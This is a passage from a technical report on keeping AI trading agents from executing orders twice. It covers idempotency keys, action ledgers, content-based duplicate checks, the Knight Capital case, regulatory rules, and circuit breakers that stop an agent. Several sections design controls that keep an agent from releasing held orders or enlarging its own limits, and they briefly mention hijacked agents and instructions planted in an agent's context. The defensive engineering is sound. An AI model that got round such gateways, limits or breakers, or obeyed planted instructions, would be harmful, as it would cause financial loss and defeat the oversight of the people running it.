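Whichever figures are right, this is the wrong goal for limiting an agent's orders. A looping agent whose orders all succeed quickly would earn a high score, and the limiter could respond by letting it place more. The system waits at least 30 seconds between changes, so ten increases of 50% would take about five minutes and turn a limit of one order a minute into more than 57. The design includes a maximum, which the firm would have to use as *r* when calculating its possible loss.

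The limits in Borjigin and colleagues' gate adapt too, but they start from a fixed budget and tighten as conditions get worse. This kind of adaptive limit is safe for a trading firm because the firm's loss can't exceed the bound it calculated for the starting budget. Raising that budget should require a person to redo the calculation.

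## Preventing a retried action from taking effect twice

The loss calculation for the trading firm assumes that the broker executes each order once. Suppose the agent orders 50 shares at up to $40 each, and the gateway gets no answer within 30 seconds. The order may have failed, may have gone through without a confirmation, or may still be in a queue and go through a minute later. The gateway gets the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't determine whether resending the order would leave the firm with 100 shares.

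The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The broker records the key of each request it executes. If a key arrives again, the broker returns the first result without buying more shares. This works only if every retry carries the same key, which is harder to ensure with an AI agent because several programs may retry the same request.

### Who may send the order again

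Many network libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. Li imitated this with a wrapper that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times. The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The library resends the request before the model receives an error, so a more careful model wouldn't have helped.

The agent framework may repeat an order after a crash. LangGraph, a popular framework, saves the agent's progress so that the agent can resume. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed agent restarts the step it was on, and LangGraph reruns any task that had started but not finished. If the crash came after the agent sent the order but before LangGraph saved the result, the agent will order again. LangChain advises developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues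 (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

The model may also call the order tool a second time. Pan points out in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property* that an ordinary program retries with the key it kept in memory, whereas a model reads the conversation and decides again what to do. If the first result is missing from the conversation, the model may plan the same purchase again, and the tool will treat it as a new request.

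Kubernetes itself can restart the whole agent. If a firm runs each portfolio rebalancing as a Job and the Job's pod fails, Kubernetes starts another, retrying up to six times by default. Kubernetes' *Jobs* warns that even if the operator asks for a single pod and no container restarts, "the same program may sometimes be started twice". For one type of Job, the page lists machine failures and evicted pods among the causes of duplicate starts. Kubernetes may also start a replacement while the old pod is still shutting down, so two copies of the agent can briefly run at once.

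The operator can reduce these repeats with a pod failure policy, which makes Kubernetes wait for the old pod to stop before replacing it. The policy can also end the Job immediately if the program exits with a specified code. The agent's program could use that code when it can't determine what happened to an order, but it can't choose its exit code if it crashes.

Retries at different layers multiply. If the network library sends each request up to four times and the Job runs up to seven times, the broker could receive the same order up to 28 times, even if the model requests it only once per run. The firm should turn off the network library's automatic retries for orders and let only the gateway resend them. Because the firm can't prevent every restart, it also needs a record of orders that persists across restarts.

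### Recording the order before sending it

That record is an action ledger, a durable list of intended actions and their known outcomes that the firm keeps outside the agent. The gateway would use it as follows:

1. Write the intended order to the ledger with a new key.
2. Mark the order as in flight and send it to the broker with the key.
3. When the broker answers, store the answer and mark the order as complete.
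4. If no answer comes, leave the order in flight and resend it with the same key.
5. If another request arrives for the same ledger entry, return the stored answer, or report that the outcome is still unknown.

The gateway has to save the key before it sends the order. If it saved the key afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave it with no key to reuse when retrying an order the broker already has. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* similarly recommends that programs that replay their steps after an interruption generate the key once, in a step whose result they save, because a key generated anywhere else changes on replay.

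The firm's four gateway replicas need to share one ledger, for example in the same PostgreSQL database as the order counts. The database should require keys to be unique, so that if two replicas try to create the same entry at once, only one succeeds. A resend shouldn't use another permit or reserve another $2,000, because the firm intends only one order.

The gateway should also refuse a request that reuses a key with different contents. When a key is repeated, the payments company Stripe returns the original charge if the details match and an error if they differ. Li copied this rule for the test. Without this check, an agent that changed its order from 50 shares to 80 between attempts could receive the result for 50 and treat it as confirmation of the order for 80.

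Some services return an error when they recognise a duplicate. AWS notes that this usually means the first attempt succeeded, so the caller should treat the error as a success. For an order, the gateway should still ask the broker how many shares it bought and at what price.

If the broker doesn't accept keys, the firm can send each order at most once. AWS offers a setting that records the start of a step before running it and, after an interruption, reports an error instead of running the step again. The developer also has to turn off retries, because the setting applies separately to each attempt. AWS says this combination guarantees that the step runs exactly once, but a crash between recording the start and sending the request would mean that the step never ran, and somebody would have to check with the broker.

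### Choosing a key that survives a retry

The idempotency key should come from outside the model. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent that made up its own reference number for each bank transfer. The simulated bank refused repeated numbers, but when the agent was restored to a point before the transfer, it made up a new number and the transfer went through twice. This happened in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 runs without a restore. They tested only one model, but nothing in the set-up required the agent to reuse a number.

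Another approach is to compute the key from the request. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this formula:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short fingerprint, and identical inputs produce the same one. The time bucket is the current time rounded down to a fixed interval, whose length the paper doesn't give. If the interval is 60 seconds, an order sent at 12:00:58 and its retry at 12:01:03 fall into different buckets, so the retry gets a new key and the broker executes both. If the agent deliberately places two identical orders at 12:00:10 and 12:00:40, they share a key and the broker executes only the first.

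A longer bucket makes a retry less likely to get a new key by mistake, but makes a deliberate second order more likely to share the first order's key. If the first order arrives at a random moment in a bucket *w* seconds long, a retry *d* seconds later gets a new key with probability *d*/*w*, or always if *d* is at least *w*. A deliberate second order *g* seconds after the first shares its key with probability 1 − *g*/*w*, or never if *g* is at least *w*.

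| Bucket | Retry after 30 seconds gets a new key | Intended second order after 5 minutes gets the old key |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 92% |

Mansoor and colleagues avoid the first error for ordinary retries by computing the key once for each tool call and reusing it within that call. The error returns if a restarted program computes the key again. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before the first retry of a Job and doubles the wait each time, up to six minutes. With 60-second buckets, an agent that restarted after a minute or more would always get a new key.

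*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) leaves out the time and computes the key from the task, the tool and its arguments. A restarted agent then gets the same key however long the restart takes, provided it sends the same arguments. But two identical orders within a task always share a key. The trading firm caps each order at $2,000, so an agent that wants $4,000 of a stock has to place two orders, which may well be identical. The second would return the result of the first, and the agent might believe it owned twice as many shares as it did.

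Like the coding agent's fingerprints, both formulas fail if the model changes a detail such as the wording of a memo. Pan would instead build the key from the agent's run, the logical step, the tool, and the customer or order the action concerns.

This works well if ordinary code turns a rebalancing plan into a numbered list of orders. The key can then combine the task's identifier with the line number. Identical orders on lines 7 and 8 get different keys, and line 7 keeps the same key after every restart.

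An agent that decides on each order as it goes has no such list. The gateway can give each tool call a ledger entry, but if the model makes the same call again, the second order gets a new entry and a new key. The firm can then catch the duplicate only by comparing the orders. The gateway can make duplicates less likely by handling retries itself and, if the outcome is still unclear, giving the model the ledger number so it can check the order later.

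### How often agents act twice

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to find out whether duplicates depend more on the model, on the program that runs it, or on the service that receives the request. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance team. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the results didn't rely on the agents' reports.

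The nine models came from five providers. Li ran all of them in a simple agent loop, and some also in three production harnesses (programs that wrap a model and carry out its tool calls): GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The 25,930 episodes covered twelve types of fault:

- four kinds of timeout, in which the request never ran, ran but lost its reply, ran 90 seconds late, or ran after an unpredictable delay of 40 seconds to two hours
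- two kinds of server error, one where the action had failed and one where it had succeeded
- a timeout halfway through a batch
- a successful request that the network delivered twice
- four plain failures, namely a brief outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed field

The table gives the results for the six strongest models in the simple loop.

| What happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
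|---|---|
| The action ran, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action ran, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request timed out and ran 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These rates apply only once the fault has occurred, so they don't show how often an agent would duplicate an order on a normal day. Agents made no duplicates in the episodes without a fault.

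The strongest models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those episodes, and in 47% of episodes with a misleading error. When the first request was still in flight, this check found nothing, so the agent sent another and both took effect. The duplication rate for this fault ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only a success and had no reason to do anything, so the choice of model made almost no difference.

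All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them used a lookup that the service documented as slow to update. They waited for that delay to pass but didn't allow for the time the request itself might still need.

The strongest models caused fewer duplicates when they could not look up the result. Their duplicate rate was 13%, compared with 28% when the lookup was always current and 31% when it lagged. They tended to trust the lookup when they had one, but otherwise they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened. A firm's operators might be slower or less well informed than Li's simulated operator, who always answered correctly after 15 simulated minutes.

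A safety wrapper similarly made one model, GPT-6 Sol, worse by sending it a message that the wrapper would check before allowing an identical retry. In episodes with a late request, the rate at which the model asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. A gateway should therefore report to the agent only that the outcome is unknown, unless it can find out.

The three production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27–30%, close to the simple loop's 26%. The wording of the task mattered more. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. In a test of six models, removing that instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could settle, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't prevent all duplicates.

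Changing the services had a much larger effect. Originally, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li then changed the services so that all 11 did. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that handled the keys badly. Agents resent late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the agent had sent its first request without a key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both the original request and the retry took effect. A gateway that assigns the keys and doesn't let the agent change them would prevent both mistakes.

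LIMBO's simulated services always handle keys correctly, but real services may not. For example, a broker that deleted its keys after a day would execute a retry that arrived later.

### Why checking first can't be enough

Li also proves that no method based only on checking can prevent every duplicate unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent:

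1. A request times out. In the first situation, it will never run. In the second, it will run *d* minutes later.
2. In the first situation, the agent can complete the task only by resending the request. Suppose its method always does so within *s* minutes.
3. A lookup may lag by up to *g* minutes. If *d* is greater than *s* + *g*, every lookup before the resend returns the same answer in both situations.
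4. The agent therefore resends in the second situation too. The original request then runs as well, and the action has happened twice.

Suppose the agent checks with the broker for five minutes, finds nothing and resends the order. If the original order reaches the market after eight minutes, the firm has bought twice. A smarter model would face the same problem, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet when it has to decide. The agent can avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then the firm gets no shares if the first order was lost.

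The agent can avoid this problem if it knows that a request can't run more than *D* minutes after the timeout. It can then wait *D* + *g* minutes before checking whether the action took effect. Li tested this approach with four models. In the table, success means the agent completed the task and every action took effect exactly once.

| Method | Success, fixed delay of 90 seconds | Success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with the variable delay |
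|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys available, and a wrapper attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting worked better than using keys when the delay was short and fixed, partly because some agents misused their keys. When the delay varied, even waiting an hour worked less well than using keys. The exact figures depend on Li's choice of delays, but any finite wait will fail if some requests can take longer.

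If a broker lets a trading firm set an expiry time on a request and rejects anything that arrives later, the gateway can wait until that time has passed and then check whether the request took effect. This would be useful with a broker that doesn't accept idempotency keys.

Keys make such a limit unnecessary. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until the service answers is safe, whether the first request never ran, ran in part, ran in full, is still on its way or arrived twice. For this to hold, the service has to execute the request for each key at most once and return the original result for repeats. If it handles batches, it also has to resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

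Checking first is still better than retrying blindly. In a simulation by Mansoor and colleagues, with 25 runs for each setting, checking cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another when faults were most frequent. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking. In a separate test, checking and then giving up led to about 20% duplicates, compared with 28% for checking and then retrying, but the test was too small to show that giving up is better.

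### When only some services honour the key

An agent can attach a key to every request and still act twice, because many services ignore keys. Sah and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often an agent recovered without duplicating the action. They tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on 12 workflows, including a wire transfer and a database change. In each trial the action succeeded, but the agent never received the confirmation. They included only trials where the agent could complete the same task when nothing went wrong.

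| Method | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Retry without a key | 21% |
| Attach a key to every request; 3 of the 12 services honour it | 33% |
| All 12 services detect repeated requests | 97% |

With duplicate detection in all 12 services, there were no duplicates in 960 trials. Of the 762 trials that counted toward the recovery rate, 21 failed, none because of a repeated action. In 17, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent called any tool. The other 4 failed at a later step, after the service had correctly ignored the repeat.

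A broker's documentation may list a field for a client reference even if the broker doesn't reject repeated orders. Before relying on keys, the trading firm should therefore send the same order twice with the same key in the broker's test system and confirm that only one executes.

Sah and colleagues interrupted four of the workflows in the middle of a change, and agents with keys recovered in none of the trials. Agents that checked first recovered in 26%, all in the one workflow where the agent could both see what was missing and complete it. A key prevents one request from running twice, but it doesn't complete a half-finished series of requests. If a rebalancing stops after the sales and before the purchases, the firm needs the ledger to see which orders remain.

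Another limitation of the test with lost confirmations is that every action in it had succeeded, so giving up was always the right choice. The method that checked before retrying stopped in seven workflows where it couldn't see the result, and scored 100% in all of them. If the first order had never reached the broker, stopping would have left the firm without its shares.

### Finding out what happened

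A firm can prevent a duplicate without knowing whether the action took place. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) separates these two problems. Xu built a program that records each action in a ledger, sends it with a key and, after a crash, queries the receiving service to find out what happened. Xu then switched off parts of the program and injected faults such as crashes and repeated requests.

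The full version repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler versions, which had no ledger of actions, repeated 117. Xu then switched off the query to the service but kept the ledger and the keys. The program still repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases where it crashed after an action took effect and before recording it, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With the query switched on, it could determine this in all 100 cases.

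With the ledger removed, there were again no repeats, which suggests that the receiving service's check on keys was enough to prevent them. But none of the 170 actions that took effect just before a fault had a completed entry afterwards, so the program's records didn't show that they had finished. The trading firm also needs those records to release money reserved for orders that didn't go through. Fifty unresolved orders at $2,000 each would use up its daily cap of $100,000.

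In a follow-up test where replies arrived late or not at all, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but never changed a case's status twice. The service accepted a status change only if the case still had its earlier status, so the second attempt failed. Agents that manage servers can use the same idea by setting a service to a total of five pods, for example, which does no harm if repeated. If an agent instead repeats a request to add two pods, the service ends up with two too many.

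Xu ran 24 constructed cases many times on single machines, and wrote both the program and the service it called. The results show clearly what each part does, but not how often a real broker would leave a firm unsure whether an action took effect. The full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, but even on the slower of two test machines it handled 3 a second, far more than the trading firm needs.

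The program could also get stuck when nothing was wrong with the action itself. It marked an action as complete only after saving evidence of the result. When Xu made this step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. This is probably the right choice for orders, but somebody has to work through the unresolved actions.

If the trading firm still wants an order after a timeout, its gateway can resend the order with the original key, and the broker will either return the first result or execute the order now. If the price has moved and the firm no longer wants the shares, the gateway should ask the broker to cancel the order by its key. If the broker answers that it has no such order, the gateway should keep the entry open, because the order may still reach the broker.

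## Detecting duplicate trades that share no identifier

Idempotency keys don't help if an agent loses the record of an order and places it again as a new order. Suppose the trading agent buys 500 shares at 10:00, and its framework then shortens the conversation and drops the result. At 10:05 the holdings page still doesn't show the shares, so the agent orders them again. The second order gets a new key, so the firm has to compare the contents of the two orders to catch the duplicate.

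*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a real duplicate trade from a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent was meant to swap 200 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, for bitcoin once a day. On 30 April 2026, the program that sent its transactions reported that the swap had failed, although it had gone through. The agent tried again, and the second swap went through three minutes after the first, so the agent spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

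Yin's remedy was to make the agent check the blockchain before repeating a transaction, to confirm that the first attempt hadn't gone through. That would have prevented this duplicate, because the first swap was already on the blockchain. It doesn't help an agent that has lost all record of its first order, since that agent doesn't know it is repeating anything. The firm therefore needs the gateway to check every order, whether or not the agent treats it as a retry.

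### Comparing the contents of two orders

The action ledger already contains the details of past orders. Before sending a new order, the gateway can search the ledger for an earlier one that matches on every field in this table. The tolerances are examples.

| Field | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Account | The same brokerage account |
| Instrument | The same security, after converting its various names to one identifier |
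| Side | Both orders buy, or both sell |
| Quantity | Within 5% |
| Limit price | Within 2% |
| Time | The earlier order is less than 30 minutes old |

The gateway should also look up the instruction each order came from, such as a particular rebalancing task. Two orders can match whether or not they share an instruction, but the instruction affects how the gateway should handle the match.

The tolerances matter because an agent that repeats a decision may use new prices. An agent that spends $2,000 at $4.00 a share buys 500 shares. If it makes the same decision five minutes later, when the price has risen to $4.05, it orders 493. Fingerprints of the exact orders would differ, but a 5% tolerance would match them. Wider tolerances catch more duplicates but also match more orders that the firm wants.

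The gateway has to include in-flight orders when it searches the ledger, and it has to run the search and write the new entry in a single step, as with the order counts.

### How far back to look

The window has to be longer than the gap between an order and its duplicate, which varies widely. In another of Yin's cases, the gap was only eight seconds. An outside service sent a webhook (an automatic web request) that triggered an agent to start rebalancing a portfolio. The request succeeded, but a proxy between the service and the agent returned an error, so the service resent the identical request.

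Yin fixed this by computing a fingerprint from the sender's identity and the exact bytes of each request. If another request with the same fingerprint arrives within 30 seconds, the receiving program returns its first response instead of starting another run.

A 30-second window is long enough to catch a retry after eight seconds, but it would have missed the two swaps, which were three minutes apart. The fingerprint also changes if the sender writes the same request differently, for example with the fields in another order. Yin acknowledges both limits. The second is acceptable for such a simple check, since a service that retries automatically usually resends the same bytes.

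The receiving program never acts on the second of two matching requests, so lengthening this window risks dropping a second rebalancing that was intended. A gateway that holds matching orders for review can use a much longer window, since a false match only delays the order. For the daily swap, a one-hour window would have caught the duplicate without matching the next day's purchase.

### Refusing, holding or asking

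ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, distinguishes two kinds of control. A hard block stops an order, and a trader can't override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can still send the order. The trading firm could use both:

- Refuse the order if it would exceed the total that its instruction allows.
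- Hold the order if a matching earlier one has an unknown outcome, and decide once the broker reports what happened.
- Ask a person if the earlier order went through and the new one comes from a different instruction.

ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. This makes a human trader stop and check the order, but an agent can re-enter the details with almost no effort. The gateway can still show the agent the earlier order and let it withdraw the new one, which may be enough if the agent repeated the order only because it lost the first result. The gateway shouldn't let the agent release the blocked order, because a hijacked agent would confirm any order.

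The people who release orders also need rules. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, recommends written steps for reviewing a soft-blocked order, a recorded reason for each release, and a supervisor's separate review of those reasons.

Referring possible duplicates to a person takes up staff time. In Yin's deployment, the agent that made regular purchases ended 28 of 87 runs by passing the decision to a person rather than repeating a transaction. Yin reports no duplicates in the 87 runs, but there was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many there would have been otherwise. A person who has to review about a third of an agent's runs may also start approving them without looking closely.

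### Twenty orders that look alike

The content check raises many false alarms when an agent splits up a large purchase. Suppose the firm tells the agent to buy 10,000 shares at up to $4 each. The maximum order is $2,000, so the agent must place twenty orders of 500 shares. All twenty have the same account, stock, side, quantity and price, and the agent sends them within about 15 minutes. Every order after the first matches an earlier one, so the gateway would flag 19 of the 20.

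Shortening the window or tightening the tolerances wouldn't solve this, because the orders are identical. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* says that blocking duplicates without unduly inhibiting trading "can be challenging".

The solution is to compare the orders with what the firm asked for, not with each other. Traders call the original instruction the parent order and the smaller orders child orders. The gateway records the parent's total when the task starts, and allows a new child order only if

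*executed* + *open* + *unknown* + *new* ≤ *parent total*

where *open* is the number of shares in orders that the broker has accepted but not yet filled, and *unknown* is the number in orders whose outcome is unclear. If the total allows the order, the gateway can ignore matches with other orders from the same parent.

Suppose the broker has executed 3,000 of the 10,000 shares, another 1,000 are open, and the gateway never got an answer about an order for 500. The agent can order 5,500 more. If the gateway counted only executed shares, it would allow 7,000 more, and the firm could end up with 11,500. *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, an article of the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading (RTS 6), similarly requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

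If the agent forgets that it placed one of the twenty orders and places it again, the gateway will probably allow the repeat because the total is still under the 10,000-share limit. The firm won't buy too many shares, because the repeat counts toward that limit. The agent buys 500 shares sooner than planned and reaches 10,000 one order early. If the whole instruction was to buy 500 shares, the gateway would refuse the repeat at once.

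The firm's limit of 20 orders per task would also stop the agent at 10,000 shares here, but only by coincidence. An instruction to buy 2,000 shares needs four orders, so the limit would allow another 16, which would buy 8,000 unwanted shares.

The agent must not be able to create or enlarge its own parent order. In the firm's design, a trusted scheduler signs a token for each task, and that token could include the parent order's total. Agents that decide on each trade as they go have no such total. The firm could instead give them a target position, such as 10,000 shares of a stock, and count current holdings and unfilled purchases toward it. An agent that decided twice to reach the target would then buy the shares only once.

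Neither method works if the scheduler issues the same instruction twice, because each copy has its own total. The gateway can still apply the content check to the instructions themselves, and ask a person to review any two that would buy roughly the same amount of the same stock on the same day. This should produce fewer false alarms than checking orders, because there are far fewer instructions.

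### Knight Capital's missing total

A US brokerage lost over $460 million in 2012 because one of its programs kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. The program, which was not an AI agent, did not check completed trades against the parent order's total.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained old code, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares executed for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this count to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still stopped correctly.

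In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order program. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting switched Power Peg back on, and the server kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router.

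| | |
|---|---|
| Parent orders affected | 212 |
| Executions | More than 4 million |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million, in 154 stocks |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Positions Knight built up | About $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short |
| Loss | More than $460 million |

Each parent order led to nearly 19,000 executions on average. The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a cap on order size probably wouldn't have helped much. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Such a control would have shown that the router had traded far more shares than customers had requested.

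Knight had other controls, but none could stop the orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit, which Knight hadn't connected to the system that sent orders. Staff watched positions on a screen that didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

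Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight's count failed because it was part of the program it was supposed to limit, so a change to that program could disable it. The trading firm should keep its parent totals in the shared ledger, outside the agent. It should also consider enforcing them with a database rule. During a gateway update, Kubernetes can run old and new replicas side by side, and an old replica might lack the check. If the database rejects any entry that exceeds the parent total, and no replica can send an order without an entry, an outdated replica can't exceed the total.

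### What US and EU rules require

Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange need controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed price or size limits or "that indicate duplicative orders". The SEC found that Knight had violated this part of the rule, among others. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

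This wording doesn't specify which fields a broker should compare or how far back it should look. FINRA faults brokers that have no duplicate thresholds or have ones that are unreasonable for their business. It recommends adapting the controls to particular products, order types and situations.

The trading firm trades through a broker, so the broker must have these controls. They probably won't replace the firm's own check, because the broker usually can't tell whether two matching orders came from one instruction or two. The broker's controls could also reject some of the twenty genuine orders for 500 shares. The firm should ask the broker how its duplicate check works before letting an agent split orders.

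RTS 6 requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times a firm has applied a trading strategy. After a number of repeats chosen by the firm, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle doesn't need to detect duplicates, so it could have stopped Knight's router even without a working share count, provided Knight had set the number low enough and the throttle worked.

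ESMA's February 2026 briefing still lists these throttles among the required controls, although a firm can leave them out if it explains why they aren't relevant to its strategies. ESMA also addresses the type of fault that Knight had. It says a firm should not only limit each child order but also check the running total of automated child orders against the parent, to prevent possible loops. The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law. The UK regulator published a review of trading firms' compliance in August 2025, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

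ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU law behind it, specifically addresses AI. An AI agent can still fall under both, because they cover trading in which a computer algorithm determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The rules apply even if a person approves each order before it goes out. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else is still responsible for complying.

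The briefing asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design their controls. It also suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component or replaces an outside supplier. A trading firm that switched its agent to a new model would have good reason to retest too. FINRA's findings on the Market Access Rule don't mention AI agents, but the rule's wording on duplicates doesn't distinguish between orders produced by a person and those produced by a program.

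### Repeats with small changes

The content check can miss a duplicate if the agent changes one of the fields it compares. In Fernandez's test of repeated transfers, for example, ACP refused or blocked most exact repeats but merely sent slightly varied ones to a person.

Each transfer had a base risk score of 55, so a person had to approve even the first. ACP's penalty for repeats raised the fourth identical request's score to 70, which is high enough for ACP to refuse it. When the account name changed each time, no two requests matched, so all ten stayed at 55.

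ACP compares only the agent, the kind of action and the resource, which in this test was the account. It ignores the amount, so transfers of $10 and $10,000 involving the same account would match. The varied requests named ten different accounts and could have been ten genuine transfers, so sending them to a person was arguably the right decision.

The rule also needs three earlier matches to take effect, so a single repeated payment gets the same score as the original. It is better suited to catching loops than duplicates.

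A firm could try to catch altered repeats with a text-similarity check, which commonly uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then measures how close the two lists are. This works poorly for comparing the fields of an order. "Buy 500 shares" and "sell 500 shares" differ by one word but have opposite effects, and the account names in Fernandez's test differed by only one digit. Two requests for the same purchase can also use quite different words, such as "buy 500 shares" and "bring this stock up to its target".

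Text similarity is more useful for free-form parts of a request, such as a payment memo or the agent's stated reason for a trade. Suppose an agent pays a supplier the same amount twice, with the memos "Invoice 1041" and "Payment for inv. 1041". These are probably duplicates, but comparing the exact text would miss them. A similarity score, however, might rate "Invoice 1041" and "Invoice 1042" as even closer, although they are probably separate bills. Extracting the invoice number and comparing it exactly would work better in both cases.

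If the firm uses a similarity score, the score should only send additional orders to a person for review. The agent writes most of the text, so a hijacked agent could reword a duplicate until it scored as different. A low score should never release an order that the gateway has held because its account, stock, side, quantity and price all match those of an earlier order.

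## Building a circuit breaker and stopping the agent

A circuit breaker makes the gateway refuse an agent's next order if its last several purchases were all mistakes, even if the new order is within every limit and matches no earlier one. The agent keeps running after a refusal and can try another order. If the fault is serious, the firm also has to shut the agent down, which on Kubernetes takes more than deleting its pod.

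### Closed, open and half-open

The terms come from electrical wiring, so they can seem backwards. A closed breaker lets actions through, and an open one blocks them.

| State | What the gateway does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Passes actions on and watches for trouble | The trigger condition holds, and the breaker opens |
| Open | Refuses actions immediately | A waiting period ends, or a person steps in |
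| Half-open | Lets a few trial actions through | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

The simple breaker in *Napkin Problem 11* opens after a few timeouts or other errors. Every request then fails immediately for 15 seconds, after which the breaker lets one request through to check whether the service has recovered.

The firm's four gateway replicas have to share the breaker's state and keep it in persistent storage, as they do with the order counts. If each replica counted only the failures it handled, an agent could fail eight times, two on each replica, without opening a breaker with a threshold of three.

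### Why a service's breaker won't stop an agent

Envoy has built-in circuit breakers, and so does Istio, which manages Envoy proxies across a cluster. They protect a service from its callers. Envoy can cap the number of connections and in-progress requests to a service, and can temporarily stop sending requests to a replica that returns several errors in a row.

A trading agent stuck in a buying loop would trigger neither control. It sends one order at a time, and the breaker stays closed because the broker fills each order and reports success.

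An agent's breaker instead protects everything else from the agent, so it has to trip on signs of harm or lack of progress, even when every request succeeds. The firm can use both kinds of breaker. If the broker is overloaded, Envoy's breaker keeps the agent's retries from making the overload worse.

### What should open the breaker

Podala Narasimha's breaker opens after repeated failed attempts to repair the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. Spending and duplicate matches are also useful triggers. The thresholds here are only examples.

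| Trigger | Example threshold | When it would open wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure on one object | Three rejected orders for one stock in 10 minutes | The exchange has suspended trading in that stock |
| Repeated refusals | Five refusals by the gateway in 10 minutes | A legitimate burst exceeds the rate limit |
| Spending | $30,000 of orders in an hour | The firm is rebalancing a large portfolio |
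| Duplicate matches | Three orders held as possible duplicates in an hour | The agent is splitting a purchase that has no recorded total |
| No improvement after a change | Two restarts that leave the error rate as high as before | The repair takes longer to work than the breaker waits |

A sudden rise in refusals is a useful trigger because, as Podala Narasimha notes, it is a strong sign that an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's context. But the breaker should count only refusals that the agent caused. If the shared order counter fails and the gateway refuses all orders, counting those refusals would open the breaker for every agent. If only a person can close it, trading would remain stopped after the counter recovered.

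An unusually high rate of calls is a less useful trigger, because a rate limit already deals with it. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for governing agents, describes a breaker of this type. The toolkit assigns agents and operations to four privilege levels and calculates a score:

*score* = (actual call rate / normal call rate) × *privilege gap*

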